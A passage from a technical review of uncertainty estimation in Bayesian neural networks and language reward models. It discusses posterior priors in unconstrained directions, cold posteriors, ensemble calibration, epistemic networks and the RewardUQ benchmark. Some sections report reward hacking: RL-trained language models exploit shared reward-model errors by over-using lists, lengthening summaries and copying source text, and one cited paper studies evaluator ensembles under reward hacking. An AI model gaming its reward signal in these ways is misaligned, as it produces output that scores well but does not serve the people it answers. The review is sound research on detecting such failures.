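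The random weight also distorts the average prediction, because hidden units are nonlinear. Suppose a hidden unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and that it receives 2 from one image and 1 from another. Now suppose a pixel that was always zero in training has the value 3 in both images, and its weight is drawn from a standard normal distribution. In a quarter of the draws, both totals are negative, so the unit outputs zero for both images. Averaged over all draws, the gap between the two outputs shrinks from 1 to 0.69, while in the best-fit network it stays at 1.

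Izmailov and colleagues prove more generally that if some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data, the matching combination of first-layer weights and bias keeps its prior distribution. When they checked this on the digits, the sampled weights matched the prior almost exactly along directions in which the training images hardly vary, while the best-fit weights were close to zero. With noise added to the test digits, a fully connected network classified 43% correctly under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 71% with best-fit weights. For the photographs, the largest gap they highlight is on heavily pixelated images, where accuracy was 44% under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 69% with best-fit weights.

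Small datasets leave more directions without variation. With 50 training digits, the sampled network classified 53% of ordinary test digits correctly, compared with 66% for the best fit. With 100 digits, accuracy was 65% and 74%, and with 1,000 both reached about 90%. Huang and colleagues' experts answered only 50 or 100 questions, so preference models are often trained on datasets of the size where this problem was most severe.

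### An attribute that both options share

Neither paper studies preferences, but the same reasoning applies to utility models under a weaker condition. The input only has to be the same for the two options in each pair, whereas for a classifier it has to be constant over the whole training set.

Suppose a letting agency asks a customer to compare flats and always shows two with the same rent. The rents vary widely from pair to pair. If the customer's utility is g(x) + w·r, where r is the rent and x describes everything else, the utility difference within a pair is

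g(x_a) + w·r − g(x_b) − w·r = g(x_a) − g(x_b)

The weight w cancels from every comparison, so its posterior remains the standard normal prior. Adding any function of rent, h(r), to the utility also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so only the prior determines how the model compares flats at different rents.

Suppose the utility difference between two flats, apart from rent, has a posterior mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If flat a costs one unit more, the total difference has a variance of 0.3² + 1² and a standard deviation of 1.04.

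| Extra rent for a | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Probability that a is better | Average choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.01 to 1.19 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1.04 | −1.45 to 2.65 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 2.02 | −3.36 to 4.56 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

A best-fit model sets w to zero and gives a choice probability of 0.65 in every row. If the customer's true weight is −1, the utility difference in the middle row is −0.4, and she takes flat a only 40% of the time. The Bayesian average of 0.62 is hardly closer to the true 40% than 0.65 is. However, the Bayesian interval for the middle row contains −0.4, while the interval for the top row, which a model with w fixed at zero would give for every row, does not. Someone who looked only at the averaged choice probabilities would miss most of this warning.

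The mean difference stays at 0.6 in this example because the utility is linear in rent. Izmailov and colleagues prove the same for linear regression with a zero-mean prior, where moving outside the range of the training data increases the uncertainty but does not change the mean prediction. In a network with hidden units, the mean can change too, so predictions of the winner may also become less accurate.

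A fixed trade-off between attributes causes the same problem. Suppose that in every pair, the flat with one unit less rent has one unit more travel time. The answers then depend only on the difference between the two weights, and the sum of the weights keeps its prior standard deviation of 1.41. The advantage of a flat that is one unit cheaper and one unit closer depends on that sum, so the model gives it an even chance of being better, although most people would readily choose it.

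The remedy is to ask about pairs in which the attribute differs. A comparison with a rent difference of d units adds d²/4 to the precision of w when both options are equally likely to be chosen, and less otherwise. Reducing the standard deviation of w from 1 to 0.3 therefore takes at least 41 questions with a difference of one unit, or 11 with a difference of two. A rule such as information gain would probably select these questions, but only if the pool of candidate pairs contains them.

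### Methods that remove the warning

Most of the methods that need less compute cope well with corrupted images because they resemble best-fit networks, but this resemblance also makes their intervals too narrow when an attribute that didn't vary in training matters. Izmailov and colleagues describe a deep ensemble as an average of approximate best fits. If rent never varied and training pulls idle weights towards zero, every member ends up with a rent weight of about zero, so the members agree. Without that pull, the rent weights stay at their random starting values, so their disagreement reflects the initialisation. Dropout doesn't widen the intervals when the weight is already zero, because removing it has no effect.

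Variational networks with independent Gaussians can reproduce the prior on a single attribute's weight if that attribute never varies, as Izmailov and colleagues note, but they cannot do so for a combination of weights. In the example with rent and travel time, suppose the answers add 10 to the precision of each weight. The sum of the weights still has a standard deviation of 1.41 under the exact posterior, but only 0.43 under the best independent approximation, which gives each weight a variance of 1/11.

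Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior called EmpCov, which gives first-layer weights a small variance in directions where the training inputs vary little. EmpCov raised one network's accuracy on noisy digits from 33% to 58%. It also brought calibration error and likelihood on the corrupted photographs to about the level of a deep ensemble. Under heavy corruption, the standard prior had been much worse than the ensemble on both measures, so its uncertainty had not risen to match its errors.

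This prior makes sense for images, because the identity of a digit doesn't depend on the corner pixels, but a customer does care about rent. If the agency used a prior variance of 0.01 for w because rent never differed within a pair, the standard deviation in the middle row of the table would fall from 1.04 to 0.32, and the interval would no longer contain the true difference. Using such a prior for preferences requires a reason to think that the attributes that didn't vary don't matter.

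### Gaps between clusters of data

Intervals can also fail to widen between two groups of familiar options. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) placed two clusters of training points in a five-dimensional space and followed the predictions of networks with one hidden layer along the line between them. Exact inference in the limiting Gaussian process gave more uncertainty in the gap than at the clusters, but variational networks with independent Gaussians and networks with dropout were often more confident in the gap.

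*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) restates a theorem that limits how much the variational networks' intervals can widen between two points. If the network has one hidden layer and meets several other conditions, the variance of the function between the points can't exceed the sum of its variances at those points. Suppose Alice has compared many temperatures below 14 degrees and many above 22. If her utilities at 14 and 22, without the additive constant, each have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard deviation at 18 degrees can be at most 0.42, even if the prior allows far more and she has never said anything about 18 degrees.

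That work argues that the problem is less general than it looks. With more inputs, the bound becomes a sum over the corners of a box around the gap in the training data. Ten inputs give 1,024 corners, so the bound constrains very little. Another theorem by Foong and colleagues shows that deeper networks can in principle represent any pattern of uncertainty. *Understanding Approximation* gives an example of a three-layer network that was more uncertain in a gap than a one-layer network.

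A loose bound doesn't guarantee wide intervals, though. In the five-dimensional experiments, the intervals were too narrow even with 32 corners. Foong and colleagues found that networks capable of representing the right uncertainty still underestimated it in practice, compared with the Gaussian process. Depth removes a mathematical obstacle, but an analyst still has to check whether training produces wide enough intervals. An easy way to check is to plot the interval along a line between two groups of options, next to the interval from a Gaussian process fitted to the same answers.

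### Novel options with familiar features

Last-layer methods, like the sampler that *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* compares with PreferenceEKF, are uncertain only about the output weights. Let z be the vector of hidden-unit outputs for an option x, and let H be the inverse of the posterior covariance of the output weights, which the Laplace formula gives approximately. Then

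standard deviation of u(x) = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

For a comparison, z is the difference between the two options' feature vectors. The formula doesn't include an option's original attributes, so a novel option gets a wide interval only if the hidden layers turn it into an unusual z. If H is diagonal with entries of 100 and 1, an option with features (1, 0) has a standard deviation of 0.1, and an option with features (0, 1) has a standard deviation of 1.

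Suppose Alice's model has a single hidden unit with output z = tanh((T − 20)/2), where T is the temperature, and that H is 100. At 25 degrees, z is 0.987 and the standard deviation of the utility difference from 20 degrees is 0.099. At 60 degrees, z is 1.000 and the standard deviation is 0.100. The standard deviation is almost the same for a lethally hot room as for a warm one because the unit's output is already close to its limit of 1 at 25 degrees.

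An activation function with no upper limit works better here. With z = max(0, T − 20), the interval is eight times as wide at 60 degrees as at 25. But no activation function helps with an attribute that the hidden layers don't use. If training has set the weights on rent to zero, two flats that differ only in rent have identical features. The standard deviation in the earlier example then stays at 0.30 however large the rent difference.

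By the same reasoning, PreferenceEKF may have a weakness when its 200 directions come from snapshots of training, because they then contain only the changes that training made. If an attribute was always zero in the warm-up data, its weights received no gradient, so none of the 200 directions involves it, apart from any general shrinkage of the weights. Random directions would involve it, which may be a reason to prefer them.

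### What counts as far from the data

How quickly an interval widens away from the data depends on the prior over functions. If the prior standard deviation is 1 and the model learns Alice's utility at one temperature exactly, Chu and Ghahramani's kernel with κ = 0.25 leaves a standard deviation of 0.999 at a temperature five degrees away, barely below the prior's. With κ = 0.01 it leaves 0.47, less than half the prior's. A handful of answers may not show which value of κ is right.

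In a network, this prior comes from both the weights and the architecture. Izmailov and colleagues tried a wide range of prior variances and three shapes of prior in their study of accurate sampling. The results changed little, and every variance did better than conventional training. They conclude that the architecture matters more than the prior on the weights.

That conclusion is based on accuracy, likelihood and calibration on ordinary test data, where the training data affect predictions much more than the prior does. In a direction in which the training data don't vary, the posterior equals the prior, so the prior alone determines the interval's width. If the prior standard deviation on the rent weight were 3, the standard deviation in the middle row of the flat example would be 3.01 instead of 1.04. Two priors can therefore produce almost the same test score even when their intervals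 for unfamiliar options differ threefold in width.

Outside knowledge is especially useful in these directions. If the agency assumes that nobody prefers a higher rent, it can restrict the standard normal prior on w to negative values. The mean difference in the middle row then falls from 0.6 to −0.2, which makes flat b the more likely choice, and the standard deviation falls to 0.67.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) let the prior depend on both the training inputs and the new ones. They simulate shifts by drawing small samples from the training data, and the resulting prior adds uncertainty for inputs far from that data. They report much better uncertainty estimates on synthetic and real datasets. For preferences, the simulated shifts would have to include pairs that differ in the relevant attributes. The agency's records contain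 no comparisons between flats with different rents, so small samples from them would not contain any either.

### Cold posteriors

In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian networks predicted better when they sharpened the posterior. They raised it to a power:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w)·p(w)]^(1/T)

The ordinary posterior has a temperature T of 1. Lower temperatures give a "cold" posterior, which concentrates on the most probable weights. If cold posteriors were generally necessary, that would suggest a problem with the usual priors or likelihoods.

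Izmailov and colleagues disagree. On a set of film reviews, a temperature of 1 gave the best accuracy and likelihood, although colder posteriors had slightly lower calibration error. Using Wenzel and colleagues' code on the photographs, they traced most of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised one network's accuracy from 85.5% to 89.6% with augmentation, but reduced it from 84.3% to 80.8% without. They argue that altered copies provide extra information that the ordinary likelihood leaves out, so some sharpening of the posterior makes up for it.

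Cold posteriors can also help on corrupted inputs. On noisy digits, a temperature of 0.001 made Hamiltonian Monte Carlo about as accurate as a conventional network. But across many corruptions, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* found gains on some kinds of noise, losses on brightness and stripes, and no significant improvement on average.

Better predictions at a low temperature are not evidence of better intervals, because lowering the temperature also narrows the intervals. Raising a Gaussian density to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, multiplies its standard deviation by √T. At a temperature of 0.1, the interval in the middle row of the flat example shrinks from [−1.45, 2.65] to [−0.05, 1.25], which excludes the customer's true difference of −0.4.

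### Experiments since 2021

Later studies support the finding that Bayesian uncertainty helps detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained networks on at most 5,000 images and found that Bayesian detection scores outperformed the corresponding scores from ordinary networks. *Bayesian Topological Convolutional Neural Nets* (2025) reports a test of gaps in the training data, using blends of two digits as inputs. For the networks it introduces, epistemic uncertainty was highest near an even blend.

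Epistemic uncertainty does not always rise steadily with distance from the training data. *Modular Bayesian Foundation Models* (2026) measured it in time-series networks, each trained on one dataset and tested on eight domains. Uncertainty rose with distance overall, but some distant domains had lower uncertainty than closer ones, and one network's uncertainty levelled off early. An engineer could use such a measure to flag a very different dataset, but not to reliably rank moderately different ones.

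Good calibration near the training data is also weak evidence of good calibration further away. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) compared methods for fine-tuning language models to answer multiple-choice questions. A Laplace approximation had the lowest calibration error on familiar questions and after small shifts. After large shifts, the paper's own method, which learns the distribution over weights during fine-tuning, was best in three of four subjects, but its calibration error there was still 11 to 17 percentage points.

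The 2021 explanation rests on a proof, so it still applies to any exact posterior in which the idle weights have independent priors. The newer results concern how well practical methods signal a shift, and they are more encouraging than the 2021 accuracy figures.

### Testing whether a region is calibrated

A model may have good intervals for some options and bad ones for others, which an average over all test cases would hide. Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues, in *Identifying Trust Regions of Bayesian Neural Networks*, look for the regions where a network's uncertainty is calibrated. They fit one network with an accurate sampler and another with an approximation that needs less computation, then measure the distance between the two predicted distributions at each test input. Neighbouring inputs with similar distances form a candidate region.

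They then apply two statistical tests within each region. The first divides each squared error by the predicted variance and takes the average, which should be close to 1. The second counts how many outcomes fall inside the 95% interval. With 200 test points and a significance level of 1%, a region passes the second test if the count is between 181 and 197.

Walker and colleagues checked this on two curves, each with one input variable. For y = x³ plus noise, the training inputs ran from −5 to 5 with the middle 30% missing, and the test inputs ran from −6 to 6. Both tests flagged the regions beyond the training range. In the central gap, two methods that treat the weights as independent passed, while a Kalman filter and a related method were overconfident or biased in at least one region.

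That does not necessarily contradict Foong and colleagues' results, because the gap was an easy one. It ran from about −1.5 to 1.5, where x³ changes by less than 7 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, so almost any smooth curve through the data would have been nearly right there. Passing the test shows that the intervals suit the true function in that region, but it does not show that they widen because data are missing.

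With preferences, an evaluator can apply the counting test to choices instead of numerical outcomes. Suppose the agency collects 200 answers about pairs like the one in the middle row, where flat a costs one unit more. The Bayesian model predicts that the customer will choose a about 124 times, but with a true weight of −1 she chooses it about 80 times. The model clearly fails the test, even though its interval for the utility difference contained the true value, −0.4. The test also requires the answers that were missing from the training data, and once the agency has them, it can use them to learn the rent weight to within about 0.15.

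## Language reward model ensembles: calibration on average and detection of errors

Reward models for text have hundreds of millions of weights or more, far too many for the accurate sampling that Izmailov and colleagues used on photographs, so researchers mostly train an ensemble and treat the disagreement among its members as epistemic uncertainty. In an early test of this approach, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that the ensemble's averaged predictions were well calibrated but that disagreement was a weak guide to where they were wrong.

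### An ensemble built on one pretrained model

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, and fine-tuning then adjusts its weights for a particular task. Gleave and Irving started from small versions of DeepMind's language model Gopher, which had 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion weights. For each member of the ensemble, they copied the pretrained weights and replaced the last layer with a randomly initialized one that outputs a single reward. They then fine-tuned the whole network on people's choices between two summaries of the same document.

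The members differed only in their random last layers and in their training data. For each member, a form of bootstrapping used a separate coin toss to give each comparison a weight of 2 or 0, so each member learned from about half of the comparisons. The weights have a mean and variance of 1. In a simple regression model, this makes the spread among the members match the sampling error of the estimate.

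The training set contained 92,858 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and the test set another 50,719. A further 2,284 comparisons of news summaries served as a test on unfamiliar documents.

### Three findings

In the first experiment, an algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random from the training set, picked one, and received the human answer to it. It repeated this until it had 4,096 answers. One rule for picking chose the comparison with the highest variance in the members' choice probabilities. Another used Thompson sampling, which draws a member at random and follows that member's predicted rewards. A third chose the comparison closest to even odds, regardless of how much the members disagreed. With the 417-million-weight model and five training seeds, none of the rules gave significantly higher accuracy than random choice. Gleave and Irving note that using a fixed set of summaries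 may understate the benefit of choosing comparisons, because an algorithm that wrote new summaries could create more informative pairs.

The choice probabilities were also well calibrated. Gleave and Irving show this in plots but don't give a calibration error. Calibration improved with larger models and more data.

To compare uncertainty with error, the researchers needed the true choice probability for each pair. One human answer gives little information about this probability, and estimating it to within 0.1 takes about 96 answers per pair. They therefore trained an "oracle" reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They drew artificial answers from the oracle, trained new ensembles on a subset of the data, and measured each prediction's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the oracle's prediction.

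The rank correlation between the variance across ensemble members and the error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. If uncertainty and error depend on each other the way two jointly Gaussian variables do, the more uncertain of two random pairs has the larger error 58% of the time at a correlation of 0.25 and 62% of the time at 0.36. Bootstrapping made no significant difference.

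### Why calibration didn't help to find the errors

When people's choices are noisy, disagreement among the ensemble members contributes little to the total uncertainty. Suppose five members estimate the probability that a person prefers one summary to another as 0.55, 0.60, 0.62, 0.65 and 0.68. The average is 0.62 and the total variance of the choice is 0.236, but the variance across members is only 0.002, less than 1% of the total. The average can be calibrated even if the members don't disagree more on the pairs the ensemble gets wrong.

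An ensemble can also be calibrated on average because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose every member gives every predicted winner a probability of 0.7, but people choose it 90% of the time in half of the pairs and 50% of the time in the other half. The ensemble is perfectly calibrated and its members never disagree, but every prediction is off by 0.2.

Gleave and Irving conclude that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are poor. They are poor for finding errors, but a correlation of 0.36 between uncertainty and error is weaker evidence of a bad posterior than it seems, because even an exact posterior wouldn't give a correlation of 1. Suppose half of the pairs have intervals twice as wide as the rest, and their errors are also twice as large on average. Some of those errors will still be small by chance, so a pair from the wide group has a larger error than a pair from the narrow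 group only 70% of the time, and the rank correlation is 0.35. A better test would compare the average squared error with the predicted variance in groups of similar pairs, as Walker and colleagues do for regions of the input space.

Small ensembles also give poor estimates of disagreement. If the members' predictions are roughly Gaussian, the standard error of their estimated variance is 100% of the variance with three members and 22% with 42. This may explain much of the rise from 0.25 to 0.36. Gleave and Irving extrapolate that ensembles of thousands might be good enough. That seems doubtful if they are right about the cause of the problem, because adding members doesn't reveal an error that all members share.

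### Five members with the same mistake

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs few comparisons because it stays close to the pretrained model, but this also limits how much the members can differ. They didn't test this explanation by varying the pretraining.

The explanation fits what happens to weights that the data don't constrain. In an exact posterior, such a weight keeps its prior distribution. In a fine-tuned ensemble, every member starts with the same pretrained value for that weight, and no comparison changes it, so every member keeps that value. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because leaving out comparisons can't change a weight that none of them affects.

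For example, suppose the pretrained model has similar representations for a good summary and one that copies a post's opening sentences. In the first pair below, option b copies the opening and option a is a better summary in new words. The second pair involves no copying. Each number is one member's estimate of u(a) − u(b).

| Pair | Five members' estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | True difference |
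|---|---|---|---|---|
| b copies the opening | −1.3, −1.5, −1.4, −1.7, −1.6 | −1.5 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Neither copies | 2.6, −0.4, 1.3, −0.9, 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.50 | 1 |

The ensemble picks the wrong summary in the first pair, where the members nearly agree, and the right one in the second, where they disagree widely. In the first pair, the truth is almost 16 standard deviations from the mean. An engineer who checked the pairs with the most disagreement would check the second pair and miss the mistake in the first.

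*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) splits each ensemble member's error into a part shared by all members and a part specific to that member. Disagreement between members reflects only the specific part. If each member's error has a variance of 1 and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the expected variance across members is 0.1. The mean squared error of a five-member average is 0.92, and with 1,000 members it is still 0.90.

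### Varying the pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the suspected cause by repeating the pretraining. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size.

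On familiar data, these 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They agreed much less on which of many summaries was best. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared pretraining and 40% of the time if they didn't. Two random picks would match 6% of the time.

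A reward model tends to overrate the summary it picks, and rescoring that summary with models that share its pretraining reveals only part of the excess. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average reward of 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining gave those picks an average of 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. The drop was therefore less than half as large with shared pretraining as with different pretraining. At the two smaller model sizes, it was little more than a quarter as large.

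Eisenstein and colleagues then compared ensembles of five reward models. They used each ensemble to pick the best of many responses from a language model, and a larger reward model to judge whether that response was better than an ordinary one from the same language model. The table shows how often it was judged better when the ensembles consisted of the largest models and scored responses by their average reward.

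| Reward model | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five models, different fine-tuning | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The judge had learned from the same preference data, so it may share some of the ensembles' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data, as a second judge. With this judge, both kinds of ensemble were again better than single models, but ensembles whose members had different pretraining were significantly better than the other kind only on summaries.

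These results support Gleave and Irving's explanation, but they do not test error detection, because most of the benefit came from averaging. Penalising disagreement by subtracting the standard deviation from the average reward gave slightly lower win rates than the plain average for both kinds of ensemble on both tasks at the largest size.

### Errors that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues also used the ensembles to train language models by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce responses with higher rewards. Even with different pretraining, the ensembles rewarded several bad habits:

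- The share of assistant replies formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long, and the longest sequence they shared with the post also doubled.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers.

Some of these errors probably came from the preference data, which all members shared. People slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both preferences. The preference data don't explain the lists, which were equally common among preferred and rejected replies. The members also had the same architecture and drew their pretraining text from the same collection, so changing the random seed still leaves several possible sources of shared error.

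Some members may have been more wrong about lists than others. Of the five language models trained on a single member's reward, only three reached about 50% lists, as the model trained on the ensemble did. Averaging the members' rewards can hide such a difference. However, a language model may fail to produce lists during training even if its reward model would have scored them highly.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well when two responses are about equally likely to be preferred, but underestimate it for responses far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves a language model towards responses far from that data, on which all the reward models can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

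Changing the base model, the pretrained model from which a reward model is built, makes more difference than one might expect from changing the seed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models based on either the Llama or Gemma family of language models. It compared two from the same developer that had the same preference data but different base models. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favoured "Freedom". Across 27 prompts of this kind, Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and ability, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships. The pattern reversed across 27 prompts that asked for the worst thing.

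If two model families rank the same answers in opposite orders, at least one of them is wrong about any given group of people. The members of an ensemble built only on Gemma could nearly all agree about "Love" because of Gemma's pretraining, with little evidence from the preference data. Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models on identical data and found that the difference between the families was surprisingly durable.

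### Epistemic neural networks

The failure might come from how Gleave and Irving built their ensemble, not from reward uncertainty itself. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra random input called an epistemic index. Each value of the index gives a different reward function, so drawing an index plays the same role as drawing weights from a posterior.

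Their version was a simple ensemble of ten small networks, or heads, on top of a frozen language model, Gemini Nano. The index selected one of the heads. A penalty kept each head close to its own random starting weights, so the heads keep different random functions where the answers give little information. This is closer to a Bayesian prior than ten copies of the same pretrained values. Like last-layer sampling, the method can't correct for information that the frozen features leave out.

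Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each prompt. The most successful method for choosing which two to compare, double Thompson sampling, drew two heads at random and took the response that each scored highest. If both heads scored the same response highest, the algorithm drew another head. A simulated chooser then compared the two responses. With about a tenth as many answers, this method matched the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000.

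The ten heads contributed to this saving. The best method with a single reward estimate needed many more answers than double Thompson sampling, although the two kinds of reward model predicted individual choices about equally well. A rule that picked the pair with the highest variance in choice probability, similar to the one Gleave and Irving tried, did well early but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it wasted questions on responses already known to be poor.

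The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Gleave and Irving picked one of 16 existing comparisons at a time and measured accuracy over all kinds of summaries. Dwaracherla and colleagues could choose from 4,950 possible pairs for each prompt and only needed to find the best responses. Disagreement can help identify the best responses even if it is a poor guide to errors in general.

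Dwaracherla and colleagues also checked the uncertainty estimates using joint predictions, which depend on disagreement between a model's heads in a way that ordinary calibration doesn't. Suppose the chooser picks response a over response b 90% of the time. One model has two heads that put the probability of this choice at 0.9 and 0.1, and another has two heads that both put it at 0.5. Both models predict 0.5 for a single choice. For two choices between the same responses, the first model gives a probability of 0.41 that response a wins both times, and the second gives 0.25. Since response a wins both times in 81% of cases, the first model scores better on average. In the experiment, the epistemic network had a much lower loss on joint predictions than a single network did.

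This is better evidence of useful uncertainty than a calibration plot, but it is still an average over many questions, so it doesn't show that the heads disagree more on the questions they get wrong. The simulated chooser was a reward model built on Gemini Pro, a larger model from the same family as Gemini Nano. If both models inherited the same mistake from pretraining, the experiment would count it as correct. Gleave and Irving's oracle has the same weakness if it started from one of their pretrained models. Eisenstein and colleagues say that epistemic neural networks may also underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* proposes a reward model whose uncertainty rises with distance from that data.

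### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later studies of question selection disagree about how many answers it saves. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, combined an epistemic neural network with continual updates to a 9-billion-weight Gemma model. With fewer than 20,000 simulated answers, they matched the results of standard training on 200,000. They extrapolate to a thousandfold saving at a million answers. The tenfold saving can't be attributed to uncertainty alone, because the standard method also lacked the continual updates and a change to the training signal that kept performance from collapsing.

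*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), however, found little or no benefit from choosing questions over asking them at random when training language models of up to 7 billion weights directly on preferences. It selected prompts by entropy and pairs by their reward difference, so the result isn't evidence against ensemble disagreement in particular. But it does suggest that the savings from choosing questions depend on how well random ones already work. The paper attributes the result partly to the strong starting knowledge of modern language models and partly to the variety of responses they produce. The savings that Carvalho Melo and colleagues reported can't be attributed to disagreement alone either, because their rule also favoured variety among the prompts.

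Reward models that share pretraining still disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models from one Gemma model and found that they gave different rewards to the same responses. It interprets this as meaningful variation in what the models learned, but the differences don't establish that the models disagree most where they are wrong. *RewardUQ*, which does compare reward intervals with people's choices, found that the size and initialisation of the base model mattered most.

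The evidence so far supports using disagreement to choose questions in some settings, but it doesn't support treating agreement as a sign that a reward is right. A more decisive test would combine reward models from several families and collect about 100 human answers for each of several hundred pairs, including responses produced by reinforcement learning. After subtracting the sampling noise in the human answers, researchers could compare the squared error of the average prediction with the variance of the members' predictions. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, the squared error would be 0.92 and the variance 0.1. The difference would show how much of the error was not reflected in the members' disagreement.

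## RewardUQ: measuring the calibration of reward intervals

Most studies of uncertainty in reward models use one method and judge it by its effect on a later task, such as choosing questions. *RewardUQ* (February 2026), from ETH Zurich, compares the intervals directly. It trains four kinds of reward model on the same preferences and checks their rewards and intervals against choices on new pairs.

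### Four sources of an interval

All four methods start from a pretrained language model. Each outputs a reward r and an uncertainty estimate u for a response. The interval runs from r − β·u to r + β·u, where β is a constant the researchers chose.

The first method is an ensemble of 20 small heads, like the one Dwaracherla and colleagues used. The heads share an embedding, the list of numbers a frozen language model uses to represent a prompt and response. The average of their rewards is r and the standard deviation is u. One penalty keeps each head near its starting weights, and a second keeps its rewards centred on zero. Without centring, each head can add its own constant to all its rewards. If the heads agree on every comparison but their constants have a standard deviation of 1, a β of 2 makes every interval ±2. The researchers call centring crucial, but the settings they selected turned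 it off for three of the ten base models.

The second method is an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, and training changes only the thin matrices. For a 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix, an adapter of the rank used here has 32,768 trainable numbers instead of about a million. Because adapters change the language model's internal features, the ensemble members can differ in those features too.

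The third method has no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons, and the result implies a reward:

r = λ · log(probability under the tuned model / probability under the original) + a term for the prompt

The last term cancels when two responses answer the same prompt. The researchers apply 20 random dropout patterns just before the model's output layer, which gives 20 rewards for each response.

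The fourth method is a Bayesian linear head. It computes the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding and uses a Laplace approximation to estimate the uncertainty about the weights.

Six of the base models come from the Qwen 3 family and have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The other four are Skywork models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are Qwen 3 models already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. RewardUQ used the adapters and dropout only on models of at most 4 billion parameters, because larger ones required too much compute. The training sets were UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons, and two others with 77,000 and 273,000. The final test used RewardBench, a public set of comparisons covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

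### Confident and unconfident predictions

A prediction is right if the response people preferred has the higher reward, and confident if the two intervals do not overlap. Four invented pairs show the possible outcomes:

| Interval of the preferred response | Interval of the rejected response | Probability of the actual choice: lower bound, estimate, upper bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.62, 0.82, 0.92 | Confident, right |
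| 0.2 to 1.8 | −0.3 to 1.3 | 0.25, 0.62, 0.89 | Unconfident, right |
| −0.1 to 0.5 | 0.9 to 1.5 | 0.17, 0.27, 0.40 | Confident, wrong |
| −0.2 to 1.0 | 0.3 to 1.5 | 0.15, 0.38, 0.67 | Unconfident, wrong |

The lower bound on the probability comes from the lowest reward in the first interval and the highest in the second, and the upper bound comes from the opposite ends. A prediction is confident exactly when both bounds are on the same side of one half.

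To rank models, the researchers combine the counts into one score:

score = CT / (T + α·F) − CF / (F + α·T)

T and F are the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident ones among them. With α = 0, the score is the share of right predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong ones that are. With α = 1, it depends much more on accuracy. The researchers chose 0.2 as a compromise. Here are three invented models, each right on 80 of 100 pairs:

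| Intervals | Confident, right | Confident, wrong | Score with α = 0 | Score with α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 40 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Zero width | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited width | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model with informative intervals is confident in half of its right predictions and a fifth of its wrong ones. With α = 0.2, it still scores lower than the model with zero-width intervals. The ranking score can therefore reward intervals that are too narrow, although it penalises those that are too wide.

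### A one-sided calibration error

The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) is meant to catch intervals that are too narrow. It sorts the predictions into bins by their lower bounds and computes

EBCE ≈ Σₘ (nₘ / n) · max(lₘ − fₘ, 0)

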